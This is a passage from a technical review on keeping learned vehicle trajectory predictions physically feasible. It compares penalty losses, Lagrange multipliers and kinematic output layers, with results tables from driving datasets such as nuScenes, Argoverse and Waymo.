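| Squared hinge | 99 | 8.02 |
| Hinge | 2 | 9 |
| Hinge | 4 or more | 8 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 1 | 7.78 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.1 | 7.98 |

With a step penalty, the total loss is also lowest at 8 once the weight exceeds 4, because moving there adds 4 to the data loss and removes the whole penalty. But training that starts at 10 stays there, since the gradient at 10 is zero.

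A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, note that the linear penalty can be exact but the squared one generally is not. The required weight depends on the data. The linear (hinge) penalty needs a weight of 12 for a target of 14 m/s², and 388 for the 202 m/s² spike in the Argoverse 2 recordings.

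### New inputs

In the example above, the acceleration was optimized directly. A real predictor learns a function from inputs to accelerations, and a penalty acts only on the inputs that occur in training. Suppose a network has learned to output 2*x* m/s² for an input *x*, and the training inputs range from 0 to 4. No training prediction exceeds the limit of 8 m/s², so the penalty is zero whatever its weight. But a new input of 5 produces 10 m/s², which is over the limit.

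Violations also persist between training points. Wiedemann and colleagues trained small networks to fit a curve that must never slope downward, penalized violations at 200 points with a linear hinge, and then checked 10,000 points. The penalty reduced the share of violating points from 24% to 0.6%, and the remaining violations were tiny, but only 2 of 100 training runs had none. This is partly because the penalty's gradient disappears as soon as a prediction becomes feasible, so later training steps can push it back over the limit. A network whose structure rules out downward slopes had no violations in any run and fitted the data slightly better than the penalized networks.

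In the same test, all 100 runs were free of violations when a second network supplied a feasible target for the slope. This method, called neural slack variables, continues to provide a gradient after violations disappear. It is still a soft constraint, so finding no violations on a dense grid is evidence of feasibility rather than a guarantee. Such a grid covers the possibilities well when fitting a curve with a single input, but no comparable grid exists for traffic scenes with dozens of vehicles.

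Diffusion models, which generate a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, have a related difficulty. In training, the network usually receives recorded trajectories with noise added. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) show in *Integration Matters* that at low noise levels these inputs are already almost feasible, so a penalty calculated on them is close to zero. When the trained network generates a trajectory, its early errors persist into the low-noise steps, where it has rarely seen infeasible inputs. They therefore run the whole generation process during training and penalize the finished trajectory. They also cite earlier work in which a larger dataset did not by itself eliminate violations.

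### Choosing the weight

Developers usually find the weight by training several networks and comparing them. Rahimi and Alahi started with a high weight on their off-road penalty and lowered it until position error was close to that of the unpenalized network. These searches take a lot of computation because every trial is a full training run. A weight's value also means little on its own because it converts m/s² or curvature into units of position error. A planner with six penalties has six weights that affect one another.

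The penalty schedule also matters. *PlanTRansformer* (2026) first trains on position and mode probabilities, then adds its penalties after this warm-up so that they do not destabilize early training. One of these penalties compares the predicted positions with those implied by the predicted heading and speed, so it penalizes inconsistency rather than exceeding a limit. Liang and colleagues continually reset the penalty's weight to the ratio of the data loss to the penalty, so that the penalty keeps its influence as violations become rare.

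In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) alternate between ordinary training steps and blocks of steps that pull the network's actions toward the nearest safe ones. In a racing task, the safety weight affected lap times less than it did with a conventional penalty, and it determined how quickly violations disappeared during training. The mathematical analysis covers only the states seen in training, and its conditions do not hold in the racing task. The method also needs more computation during training.

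### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that training adjusts according to the violations it finds. The developer specifies the permitted level ε of some quantity *g*, and after each step the multiplier λ changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(g - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where η is a step size. The multiplier grows while the constraint is violated and shrinks when there is room to spare. In the example with a target of 10 and a limit of 8, λ multiplies *a* − 8 and the best response to a given λ is *a* = 10 − λ/2. With η at 1 and λ starting at zero, the multiplier takes the values 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 on its way to 4, and the acceleration goes from 10 to 9, 8.5, 8.25 and 8.125 on its way to 8. The developer never has to know that 4 is the right weight.

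Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that non-negotiable requirements call for methods of this kind instead of fixed weights. In one of their tests, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of 20 multiplier step sizes on the same grid did. The multipliers added about 5% to training time in this test and under 2% in a larger one.

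They criticize losses that add the constrained quantity itself with a fixed weight, which would reward a predictor for accelerating less even when it is well within the limit. They explicitly exempt penalties that act only on violations, such as the hinge. A hinge still requires searching for a good weight, although any sufficiently large weight will do in simple cases.

Wiedemann and colleagues obtained less favorable results. In their curve-fitting test, plain multipliers produced 2 violation-free runs out of 100, the same number as the penalty, and the violations were larger with multipliers. An augmented Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with a squared penalty, produced 73. Their task was harder because the limit had to hold at every point, which requires a separate multiplier for each. These multipliers drop to zero where the limit is satisfied, which removes the constraint's gradient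 there. The other study constrained only an average over the data, so it needed one multiplier, which every example helped update. Keeping a whole trajectory feasible is closer to the curve-fitting task.

Driving research has adopted both versions. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a planner with multipliers that adjust to the rates of several kinds of violation, including driving off the road, and give more weight to the worst. A limit on the average rate still allows individual plans to break the rule. *Learning Smooth SE(3) Trajectories under Left-Invariant Riemannian Metrics* (2026) applies an augmented Lagrangian to limits on rotation speed and its rates of change. The paper checks these limits at sampled points along the trajectory and describes the enforcement as soft.

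### Competing gradients

The data loss and the penalty can call for opposite changes to the same parameters. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_{\text{data}}\cdot g_{\text{penalty}}}{\lVert g_{\text{data}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{penalty}}\rVert}$$

If it is positive, a small step can reduce both losses. If it is negative, reducing one loss tends to increase the other, and *Resolving gradient pathology in physics-informed epidemiological models* (2026) lists slow convergence, oscillation and poor final solutions among the consequences. In the example with a target of 10, the two gradients oppose each other at every value between 8 and 10. This is harmless when training adjusts a single number, which settles where the gradients balance. But a network shares its parameters across all scenes, so a step that removes a violation in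 one scene can increase the position error in many others.

Gradients can also differ greatly in size. *PDE-aware Optimizer for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this problem from conflicts of direction and notes that the larger gradient then almost entirely determines the outcome. Acceleration penalties are prone to this problem when a network outputs positions. At steps of 0.1 seconds, moving one point by 1 centimeter changes the calculated acceleration there by 2 m/s², so a hinge of weight 1 has a slope of 200 with respect to that point's position. The squared position error of a point 10 centimeters off has a slope of 0.2.

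Most measurements of such conflicts come from physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations through penalties on deviations from them. In *Dual Cone Gradient Descent for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024), the gradients conflicted in about half of all training steps. The share may differ for motion predictors, whose data losses and penalties are structured differently. *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of loss terms. A planner with six penalties and one data loss has 21 pairs of terms that could conflict.

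Some methods, known as gradient surgery, remove the conflicting parts of the gradients before each step. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) found that the optimizer, which converts gradients into parameter changes, can reintroduce the conflict afterward. Correcting the final update instead reduced errors by up to 98.2% in individual settings, again on differential equations.

### A penalty combined with a motion model

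Penalties and motion models often appear in the same predictor, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2025), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction*, describe such a combination. Their network outputs controls, and a motion model without trainable parameters turns these into positions. In one version the controls are acceleration and yaw rate, the speed at which the vehicle's heading turns. In another they are forward and sideways velocities. The training loss has three terms:

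$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + L_{\text{delta}} + L_{\text{offroad}}$$

The mean squared error $L_{\text{MSE}}$ compares predicted and recorded positions. The delta-loss, the penalty that contains the expert knowledge, adds 1 for each time step at which any control is outside its permitted range. For acceleration, the paper gives 8 m/s² as the largest value in normal driving. The off-road loss draws the predicted trajectory as a black-and-white image and counts the pixels outside the drivable area. The limits on the controls are soft even though the predictor contains a motion model, because nothing clips the controls. If the network outputs an acceleration of 100 m/s², the motion model will execute it.

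On Argoverse 1, accelerations ranged from −34 to 138 m/s² after training without the delta-loss, and from −1.23 to 5.37 m/s² after training with it. These ranges include only the maximum value from each scenario, so they may leave out the hardest braking. The printed delta-loss could not have caused the change, because it is a step with no gradient. Presumably the software uses a different function, or the two training runs differed in some other way. The new maximum is also well below 8 m/s², although a penalty on violations alone should not suppress accelerations of 6 or 7 m/s². Fertig and colleagues remark that the effect resembles scaling.

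The accuracy gain comes from the motion model. Without it, the average displacement error over 3 seconds was 2.2 meters, compared with 1.60 to 1.73 meters for the four versions that include it. The paper does not report how the delta-loss affects displacement error.

### Measured effects

*FeaXDrive*, which plans a path for the ego vehicle, provides the clearest measurement of the effect of penalizing violations of vehicle limits. It applies a squared hinge penalty to curvature above a limit. At low speed, the limit is 0.166 per meter, based on the turning circle of the minivan that recorded the data. Above about 6 m/s, the limit tightens to keep sideways acceleration below 6 m/s². The table shows this result alongside those of Rahimi and Alahi, who added an off-road penalty to two existing predictors, Wayformer and AutoBots.

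| Model and dataset | Violation measure | Without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy or planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeaXDrive, NAVSIM | Share of scenes over the curvature limit | 7.51% | 0.13% | Score 86.56 → 86.57 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | Off-road distance | 2.73 | 1.58 | minADE 1.08 → 1.07 m |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | Off-road distance | 0.68 | 0.28 | minADE 0.87 → 0.87 m |
| AutoBots, nuScenes | Off-road distance | 1.93 | 1.09 | minADE 1.27 → 1.26 m |
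| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | Off-road distance | 0.30 | 0.21 | minADE 0.92 → 0.86 m |

The curvature penalty reduced the number of scenes with violations from 912 to 16. Of the original 912, 677 involved speeds below 2 m/s, where small position errors produce large curvatures. The test checked only the curvature limit used in the penalty, so it does not show whether the predictions met other limits, such as the one on braking.

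Later training can undo the improvement. The complete planner, which also steers its trajectories toward the road while generating them, exceeded the curvature limit in 0.88% of scenes. Reinforcement learning to raise the planning score increased this rate to 5.79%, or to 2.40% when the training included a reward for feasibility. The rate for a competing planner, ReCogDrive, rose from 8.05% to 15.5% after similar training without such a reward.

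Rahimi and Alahi apply a hinge penalty to the signed distance from the edge of the drivable area, which is negative inside and positive outside. Their off-road figures are distances rather than rates, because they sum this excess, including a safety margin, over all steps and average it over the modes. The penalty reduced the off-road distance by 30 to 59%, while the average displacement error stayed the same or improved. They then tested the networks on scenes with artificial turns added to the road ahead. In these scenes on nuScenes, the penalized Wayformer had an off-road distance of 7.41, better than the original network's 8.89 but far worse than the original network's 2.73 on unaltered roads.

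If a penalty is computed only at a vehicle's center, a corner can be off the road without being penalized. *SV-WAM* (2026), another end-to-end planner, therefore computes the penalty over the vehicle's whole footprint. It first simulates how a controller would follow the plan, then applies the penalty to the simulated motion, which may differ from the planned positions.

### The case for penalties

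A penalty adds no computation when the predictor is in use, which matters for software that must predict the motion of dozens of road users several times a second. It does slow training. In the curve-fitting test by Wiedemann and colleagues, training took 32 seconds with the penalty and 23 without.

The developer also does not need an exact motion model. The penalty can use any measure of violation with a useful gradient, including measures that are not in any vehicle model, such as distance from the road. Existing networks can keep their architecture, and a penalty can be combined with a stricter method, as in Yu and colleagues' correction step, which has its own training penalty. Ramirez and colleagues consider penalties the natural choice for preferences without a clear threshold, such as passenger comfort.

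Finally, a soft limit still allows a model to predict real motion that exceeds it. A predictor that clips acceleration at 8 m/s² can never forecast 12, and training gets no gradient through a control at its bound. In the example with a noisy target, a hinge of weight 4 produces a prediction of 8 when the target is 10, and a prediction of 10 when the target is 12. A squared hinge of weight 9 produces only 8.4 for the target of 12, because it shrinks every excess to a tenth. A developer who wants to suppress noise but keep rare emergency maneuvers would therefore prefer the linear hinge with a moderate weight. Some impossible forecasts will also get through, since the penalty is the same for a hard stop and a faulty recording of the same size.

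## Building a motion model into the output layer

A penalty makes impossible forecasts rarer, but the trained network can still produce them. With a kinematic layer, the network predicts controls and a motion model turns them into positions. The layer keeps the controls within set limits, which rules out some impossible forecasts entirely because no input can produce a trajectory that exceeds those limits. Janjoš (2024) calls this approach action-space prediction in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories for Autonomous Driving from Latent Features*.

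In published tests, the layer consistently removes violations of the limits built into it. In some tests it doesn't reduce accuracy, but in others it raises the position error by about a quarter.

### From controls to positions

Many later papers build on the layer by Cui and colleagues. It is a chain of identical nodes, one for each future time step, and produces a trajectory as follows:

1. The first node receives the vehicle's current position, heading and speed from the tracking software.
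2. The network predicts an acceleration and a steering angle for this step.
3. The node clips both to the permitted range, which is ±8 m/s² and ±45 degrees for a midsize sedan.
4. The node applies the bicycle equations for one time step of 0.1 seconds and outputs the new state.
5. The next node takes this state as its starting point and repeats the process with the next pair of controls.

Sixty nodes give a 6-second trajectory with a heading and speed at every point, so later software does not have to infer them from positions. To cover several modes, the network predicts a separate sequence of controls for each.

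Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s and the network outputs an acceleration of −12 m/s², which the node clips to −8 m/s². After one step, the car has moved 1 meter and slowed to 9.2 m/s. The braking does not affect the position until the second step because the node uses the forward Euler method, which moves the car at the speed it had when the step began.

### How a position loss trains the controls

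Datasets do not record other drivers' steering and pedal use, so there are no correct controls to compare with the predicted ones. Training instead compares the final positions with the recorded ones. Because every operation in the chain is differentiable, backpropagation can calculate how much each control contributed to the error. Cui and colleagues train their layer with the same loss as the unconstrained network.

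The contributions are very uneven. For a car driving in a straight line, the position after *H* steps is

$$p_H = p_0 + H\,\Delta t\,v_0 + \Delta t^2 \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} (H-1-k)\,a_k$$

With 60 steps of 0.1 seconds, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration in the first step moves the endpoint by 0.59 meters, while the same change in the second-to-last step moves it by 1 centimeter. The last acceleration doesn't affect any position, so a pure position loss never trains it. Steering errors grow similarly. At 10 m/s, turning the car 1 degree too far at the start shifts the endpoint sideways by about a meter.

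This structure also reduces jitter. A layer with a limit of 8 m/s² can still produce the forward-and-back zigzag described at the beginning, but with an amplitude of at most 2 centimeters instead of 10.

### Clipping, squashing and vanishing gradients

A clip leaves values inside the range unchanged and sets everything outside it to the nearest limit. Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Differentially Constrained Motion Models for Graph-Based Trajectory Prediction*, bound their controls in this way:

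$$\mathrm{clip}(u) = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u)\bigr)$$

The function is flat outside the range, so its gradient there is zero. If the network outputs −12 m/s² for a car that actually brakes at 3 m/s², the loss is large, but changing the output to −11.9 would not alter the trajectory, so that time step contributes nothing to training. The network may still recover, because it uses the same parameters for other time steps and scenes that do have a gradient. Penalizing raw outputs beyond the limit would also restore the gradient.

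The alternative is to squash the output with a smooth function. Girase and colleagues, Baden and colleagues and Abouelazm and colleagues all use a scaled hyperbolic tangent:

$$a = a_{\max}\tanh(z)$$

Here *z* is the raw output of the network. The gradient never reaches zero, but it shrinks as the acceleration approaches the limit. With a limit of 8 m/s², the gradient falls to 19% of its value at zero acceleration when the acceleration is 7.2 m/s², and to 2% at 7.92 m/s². The network can approach full braking but never reach it, and it learns slowly near it.

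Some limits take extra work to enforce because they apply to the state rather than to a single control. Baden and colleagues cap walking speed at 10 m/s by reducing the acceleration at any step that would take a pedestrian above it. If a model's control is the turning rate, enforcing a curvature limit requires a bound on that rate that changes with speed. With a curvature limit of 0.3 per meter, a car can turn at up to 3 radians per second when driving at 10 m/s, but only 0.3 radians per second at 1 m/s.

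### What the layer guarantees

Let $f$ be the motion model for one step, $U$ the permitted range of controls and $\hat{s}_0$ the tracked starting state. For every input, and whatever the network has learned, the predicted states satisfy

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, u_t), \qquad u_t \in U$$

Cui and colleagues do not include a friction limit, so their layer allows the impossible turn at 15 m/s described earlier. Within a tenth of a second, it also lets the acceleration jump from −8 to 8 m/s² and the front wheels swing from full left to full right. The dynamics residual defined earlier is zero by construction if the test uses the same motion model and time-stepping method.

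Clipping the controls is as important as the motion model itself. Without a clip or a penalty on the controls, Fertig and colleagues' hybrid network reached accelerations of 138 m/s² despite its motion model.

The wrong motion model can reintroduce an error that the layer was supposed to remove. A unicycle model moves a point in the direction the vehicle faces, but datasets usually record a car's center, which travels at an angle to the body in a turn. A unicycle layer that outputs center positions therefore gets the heading wrong in tight turns. The error is 13 degrees at a radius of 6 meters, as calculated earlier, and the bicycle model avoids it.

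### Errors in the starting state and the wheelbase

A kinematic layer has to start from the tracked state, including any error in it, whereas an ordinary predictor can place its first point anywhere. If the tracker has a car's heading wrong by 2 degrees, a forecast at 15 m/s ends about 3 meters to the side after 6 seconds unless the network compensates. Without compensation, a speed error of 1 m/s puts the forecast off by 6 meters over the same time. The network can learn to correct typical errors, but the forecast then contains steering or braking that the driver never performed.

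In the bicycle model, a stopped car cannot change its heading. This prevents the pivoting on the spot that causes many violations, but it also means that a wrong heading persists until the car moves. The equations also allow negative speeds, so a forecast that brakes for too long ends up in reverse unless the developer sets a minimum speed of zero.

*Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how these errors accumulate. A predictor drives one simulated car through a recorded roundabout for 5 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the car executes the first step of the current forecast, and the predictor makes a new forecast from the resulting state. Some versions also smooth the motion by blending each new forecast with the previous one. The table gives averages over 100 scenarios.

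| Network output | Smoothing | Forecast error over 3 s (m) | Simulation error over 5 s (m) | Jerk (m/s³) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | No | 0.57 | 15.56 | 207.65 | 32% |
| Controls for a bicycle model | No | 0.55 | 9.69 | 2.51 | 22% |
| Acceleration along two axes | No | 0.65 | 10.76 | 8.49 | 27% |
| Positions | Yes | | 10.08 | 73.42 | 24% |
| Controls for a bicycle model | Yes | | 7.88 | 8.61 | 18% |
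| Acceleration along two axes | Yes | | 5.93 | 11.10 | 14% |

Predicting positions and predicting bicycle-model controls give nearly the same forecast error, but the position-based car drives erratically once it depends on its own output. The bicycle layer removes most of the jerk. The car's heading still oscillates in some scenarios, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the bicycle model's sensitivity to the initial heading. They think this is probably why the simpler model, which depends only on the starting velocity, does best after smoothing. The collision rates are rough, since 100 scenarios are too few to distinguish 18% from 22%.

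The bicycle model also needs the distances between the car's center and its axles. Cui and colleagues estimate them from the tracked vehicle. Chang and colleagues have the network estimate where the center lies between the axles, but they use the vehicle's full length as the distance between the axles. For a car 4.5 meters long with axles 2.7 meters apart, using the full length raises the smallest possible turning radius at 45 degrees of steering from 3 to 5 meters. The unicycle model doesn't need these distances, but it applies the same curvature limit to a small car and a bus.

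### Carrying uncertainty through the model

Many predictors output a Gaussian distribution around each position, with a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the forecast is. A kinematic layer then has to convert uncertain controls into uncertain positions. Westny and colleagues use the prediction step of an extended Kalman filter:

$$P_{k+1} = F_k P_k F_k^{\mathsf T} + G_k Q_k G_k^{\mathsf T}$$

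*P* is the covariance matrix of the state, which gives the variance of each quantity and how their errors are related. *F* describes how a small change in the current state alters the next one. *Q* is the uncertainty of the controls, which the network predicts, and *G* maps it to the state.

Zheng, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Stochastic Kinematic Models for Probabilistic Motion Forecasting in Traffic*, derive simpler formulas that track only standard deviations. If the network predicts the velocity along the *x* axis with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$, the position uncertainty grows as

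$$\sigma_{x,t+1} = \sqrt{\sigma_{x,t}^2 + \sigma_{v,t}^2\,\Delta t^2}$$

Models that include a heading can replace sine and cosine with linear approximations around the predicted heading, because the sine of a Gaussian variable is not itself Gaussian.

The simplification underestimates position uncertainty when the network predicts accelerations. If each acceleration has an independent error of 1 m/s² and the horizon is 60 steps of 0.1 seconds, the Kalman filter gives a final position uncertainty of 2.65 meters, while the simplified formulas give 0.42 meters. The simplified formulas treat the speed errors at different steps as independent, but a car that is faster than predicted at one step will probably be faster at the next. The network can compensate by predicting larger errors, but the uncertainty still grows too slowly toward the end of the horizon.

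With either method, the feasibility guarantee covers only the central trajectory. Positions drawn from the distributions one step at a time would jump about as they do with any unconstrained predictor. To get feasible samples, a program has to draw controls, clip them and roll them forward through the motion model.

Zheng and colleagues compared several versions on the Waymo dataset, using a network reduced from 65 million to 2 million parameters. The table gives minADE for vehicles, in meters.

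| Output | All training data | 1% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.813 | 1.474 |
| Cui-type layer, fixed uncertainty | 0.872 | 1.663 |
| Cui-type layer, uncertainty learned separately | 0.815 | 1.308 |
| Acceleration and steering, uncertainty carried forward | 0.822 | 1.293 |
| Speed and heading, uncertainty carried forward | 0.810 | 1.353 |

With little data, a motion model helps considerably as long as the network can express its uncertainty. With the full dataset, the differences nearly vanish. Letting the uncertainty vary matters more than whether it passes through the motion model or the network learns it separately. The study did not measure violations.

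### Feasibility at no cost in accuracy

Cui and colleagues tested their layer on 240 hours of driving in several US cities, which gave 7.8 million examples of moving vehicles. All the networks in the table use the same architecture before the output stage, apart from one with an added recurrent layer. The errors are for the most probable mode, 6 seconds into the prediction.

| Output | Position error (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Infeasible trajectories |
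|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.25 | 7.69 | 26.0% |
| Differences between positions | 4.28 | 7.55 | 27.3% |
| Positions from a recurrent layer | 4.25 | 7.20 | 22.9% |
| Positions and headings, separately | 4.32 | 7.09 | 20.7% |
| Model with constant turning rate and acceleration | 4.61 | 8.68 | 0.0% |
| Kinematic layer | 4.21 | 4.92 | 0.0% |

The position error improved by only 1%, but the heading error fell by more than a third. Part of the heading gain comes from weak baselines, since the first three networks don't output headings and theirs are inferred from successive positions. The fourth does predict headings, but its heading error is still more than 2 degrees higher than the kinematic layer's. The recurrent network's results show that a step-by-step structure is not enough for a network to learn the bicycle equations by itself. The kinematic layer's rate of zero is expected, because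 the test checks only the turning radius, which the layer limits.

Girase and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different division of labor. Their predictor, PTNet, takes possible routes for each car from the lane map and adds one that does not follow the map. For each route, the network predicts only a sequence of accelerations between −8 and 8 m/s². A classical steering rule called pure pursuit does the rest. At every step it looks for the point on the route at a distance *L* of 10 meters from the car and steers along the arc that leads there. If this point lies $x_g$ meters to the side, the curvature is

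$$\kappa = \min\left(\frac{2|x_g|}{L^2},\ \kappa_{\max}\right)$$

PTNet caps curvature at 0.3 per meter but never reaches that cap. A point 10 meters away can be at most 10 meters to the side, so the curvature computed from it cannot exceed 0.2 per meter. PTNet therefore cannot turn in a radius below 5 meters, although a typical car can manage about 4.

The comparison model, GoalNet, uses the same routes and encoder but does not constrain the positions it outputs. The table gives the share of trajectories on nuScenes that break each limit.

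| Limit | GoalNet | PTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 65.16% | 0% |
| Braking | 0.06% | 0% |
| Acceleration | 0.76% | 0% |
| Centripetal acceleration | 16.64% | 9.49% |
| Sideways speed | 0.43% | 0.27% |

The average displacement error was almost identical, at 2.05 meters for GoalNet and 2.04 for PTNet. PTNet's predictions were slightly more accurate along the route and slightly less accurate to the side of it. PTNet also needed about half as much training data as GoalNet to reach the same error, presumably because it did not have to learn how cars move.

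PTNet eliminated violations of the limits it enforces, but only reduced violations of centripetal acceleration, which it does not limit. At the tightest curvature it allows, a car exceeds 10 m/s² above about 7 m/s. Replacing the constant $\kappa_{\max}$ with the smaller of 0.3 and $10/v^2$ would enforce a 10 m/s² limit too. If the network predicted too high a speed into a bend, the forecast path would run wide, and the position loss would push the network to predict earlier braking.

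When Girase and colleagues had the networks predict three speed profiles per route instead of one, GoalNet's centripetal violations rose from 16.64% to 25.86%, while PTNet's fell from 9.49% to 7.90%. The ordinary loss trains only the prediction closest to the actual trajectory, so without a motion model, little keeps the other predictions realistic.

### Simpler models and better integrators

The study by Westny and colleagues is the main evidence against bicycle models in the output layer. They attached different motion models to the same graph neural network and trained it on drone recordings of German highways and roundabouts. The network takes up to 3 seconds of past motion as input and predicts the next 5 seconds, in steps of 0.2 seconds.

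| Motion model | Controls | Average error, highway (m) | Average error, roundabout (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | Velocity along two axes | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Double integrator | Acceleration along two axes | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Triple integrator | Jerk along two axes | 0.32 | 1.45 |
| Unicycle | Acceleration and turning rate | 0.28 | 1.29 |
| Bicycle | Acceleration and steering angle | 0.28 | 1.24 |
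| Learned second-order model | Learned | 0.27 | 0.98 |

The choice of motion model makes little difference on highways, but on roundabouts the bicycle model's error is a quarter higher than that of the two simplest models. Westny and colleagues conclude that simple integrators are adequate for accurate prediction.

They did not measure violations, however, and the simplest model, a single integrator, permits impossible motion because it lets the network set a new velocity at every step. A car can go from 10 m/s to a standstill in 0.2 seconds, a deceleration of 50 m/s². The double integrator is a better alternative to bicycle layers. It limits acceleration in every direction, including sideways, so it comes closer to a friction limit than most of them do, but it still lets a car slide sideways from a standstill.

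The method used to step through the equations had an even larger effect than the motion model:

| Method | Bicycle model, roundabout (m) | Double integrator, roundabout (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| Heun | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 1.24 | 0.99 |

Forward Euler moves a car in the direction it faced at the start of each step, ignoring any turn during the step. A car driving around a circle of 10 meters radius at 10 m/s turns by 0.2 radians in a step of 0.2 seconds, so Euler's whole path points 0.1 radians too far outward. After half a circle, the car is 2 meters from where it should be. Heun's method averages the rates at the start and provisional end of each step, which reduces the error to 7 centimeters. Euler's error is proportional to the step length, so it is half as large in layers that use steps of 0.1 seconds.

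Geometry alone cannot explain the difference, because the double integrator has no heading and still became much worse with Euler. A network can also learn controls that offset most of the integration error. The loss may partly explain the difference. With Euler, the first predicted position depends only on the starting state, so the network cannot correct it, and Westny and colleagues' loss heavily penalizes errors where the predicted uncertainty is small. For the double integrator, switching to Euler raised the measure that this loss minimizes from −0.17 to 5.67, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

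Better methods add little computing time once the network is in use. Most combinations needed less than a millisecond per vehicle on a data-center graphics processor. The exception was a method that adjusts its own step length, which took much longer in both training and prediction without improving accuracy.

### A layer for every type of road user

Trajectron++, a 2020 predictor by Salzmann and colleagues, used a unicycle model for wheeled vehicles and a single integrator for pedestrians. Baden and colleagues kept the unicycle for cars and cyclists but used a double integrator for pedestrians. They added these motion models as layers to HPTR on Argoverse 2.

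HPTR normally trains with a loss based on Gaussian distributions. Baden and colleagues did not carry uncertainty through their layers, so they replaced that loss with the Huber loss, which depends only on the distance between positions. This makes their results harder to interpret, because their version differs from the best published HPTR in its loss and training length as well as its motion model.

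| Network | Passes through the training data | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Infeasible trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTR, original loss | 75 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 87.7% |
| HPTR, Huber loss | 15 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 99.6% |
| With kinematic layers | 15 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 0% by construction |
| With kinematic and new interaction layers | 15 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 0% by construction |
| Final network | 30 | 0.90 | 1.51 | 0% |

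With equal training, the kinematic layers alone raised minADE by 28%. New layers for interactions between road users, which are unrelated to feasibility, then recovered part of the lost accuracy. Baden and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, and comparing the final network with the retrained HPTR supports this. But the final network appears to have had twice as much training, since the retrained HPTR's figures are the same as in the 15-pass comparison.

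The layers increased minADE by 11% for pedestrians, 26% for vehicles and 36% for cyclists, who make up only 2% of the data. The paper lists limits only for vehicles and pedestrians. If cyclists share the vehicles' curvature limit, the layer excludes turns that a bicycle can easily make.

### Why the cost differs between studies

Each row below compares predicting unconstrained positions with using a bicycle or unicycle model, except that Westny and colleagues' baseline predicts unconstrained velocities. Baden and colleagues' figures also include pedestrians. Errors are comparable only within a row.

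| Study | Data | Error without (m) | Error with (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Own recordings | 4.25 | 4.21 | −1% |
| Girase and colleagues | nuScenes | 2.05 | 2.04 | 0% |
| Chang and colleagues | Roundabout | 0.57 | 0.55 | −4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, learned uncertainty | Waymo | 0.813 | 0.815 | 0% |
| Westny and colleagues | Highways | 0.25 | 0.28 | +12% |
| Westny and colleagues | Roundabouts | 0.99 | 1.24 | +25% |
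| Abouelazm and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | 0.88 | 1.10 | +25% |
| Baden and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | 0.82 | 1.05 | +28% |

The recordings explain part of the pattern. Cui and colleagues' tracking software used the same bicycle equations as their layer, so the positions they scored against already resembled the layer's output. Girase and colleagues made sure their recordings satisfied every limit, and Waymo has the lowest measurement noise of the datasets discussed earlier. But in Argoverse 2, 27% of recorded trajectories break the limits. An unconstrained network can raise its score by imitating this noise, which a kinematic layer cannot reproduce.

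Baden and colleagues attribute the initial loss of accuracy to these infeasible recordings. But in their own results, the error for pedestrians rose by 11% even though the double integrator can reproduce the recorded pedestrian tracks almost perfectly, which suggests another cause. The overall increase also seems too large for their explanation. If the replay error of 0.21 meters is independent of the network's own error of 0.82 meters, it would raise the total to only about 0.85 meters, instead of 1.05.

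The second, more likely cause is that a network is harder to train when its outputs pass through a motion model. Early controls influence every later position, bounded controls lose their gradient near the limits, and errors in the starting state affect the whole trajectory. Westny and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their triple integrator has no wheel or heading constraints, yet it was still among the worst models on roundabouts. They also found that training on recorded speeds as well as positions notably improved the results, and developers can do this without weakening any guarantee. Their loss could not include heading because it does not account for angles wrapping around after a full circle.

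No study has varied the recordings, the integrator and the training separately on one network, so how much each contributes to the increase in error remains uncertain. The table does show that the method need not increase error. A developer who finds a large increase should check the data, the step length and the training loss before removing the layer.

### Keeping the path between road boundaries

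A kinematic layer has no information about the road, so a feasible trajectory can drive straight into a field. Abouelazm and colleagues add a constraint on where the path may go. From the lane map, their software extracts up to six directions in which a vehicle could legally continue. It describes each by a left and a right boundary, with a point every meter for up to 150 meters. For every pair of opposite boundary points $l_i$ and $r_i$, the network predicts a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which places the path at

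$$q_i = w_i\,l_i + (1 - w_i)\,r_i$$

The path stays between the boundaries whatever the weights are. The network also predicts accelerations, and the pure pursuit rule turns the path and accelerations into a trajectory. The rule uses the same 10-meter lookahead distance as PTNet, so the smallest turning radius is also 5 meters.

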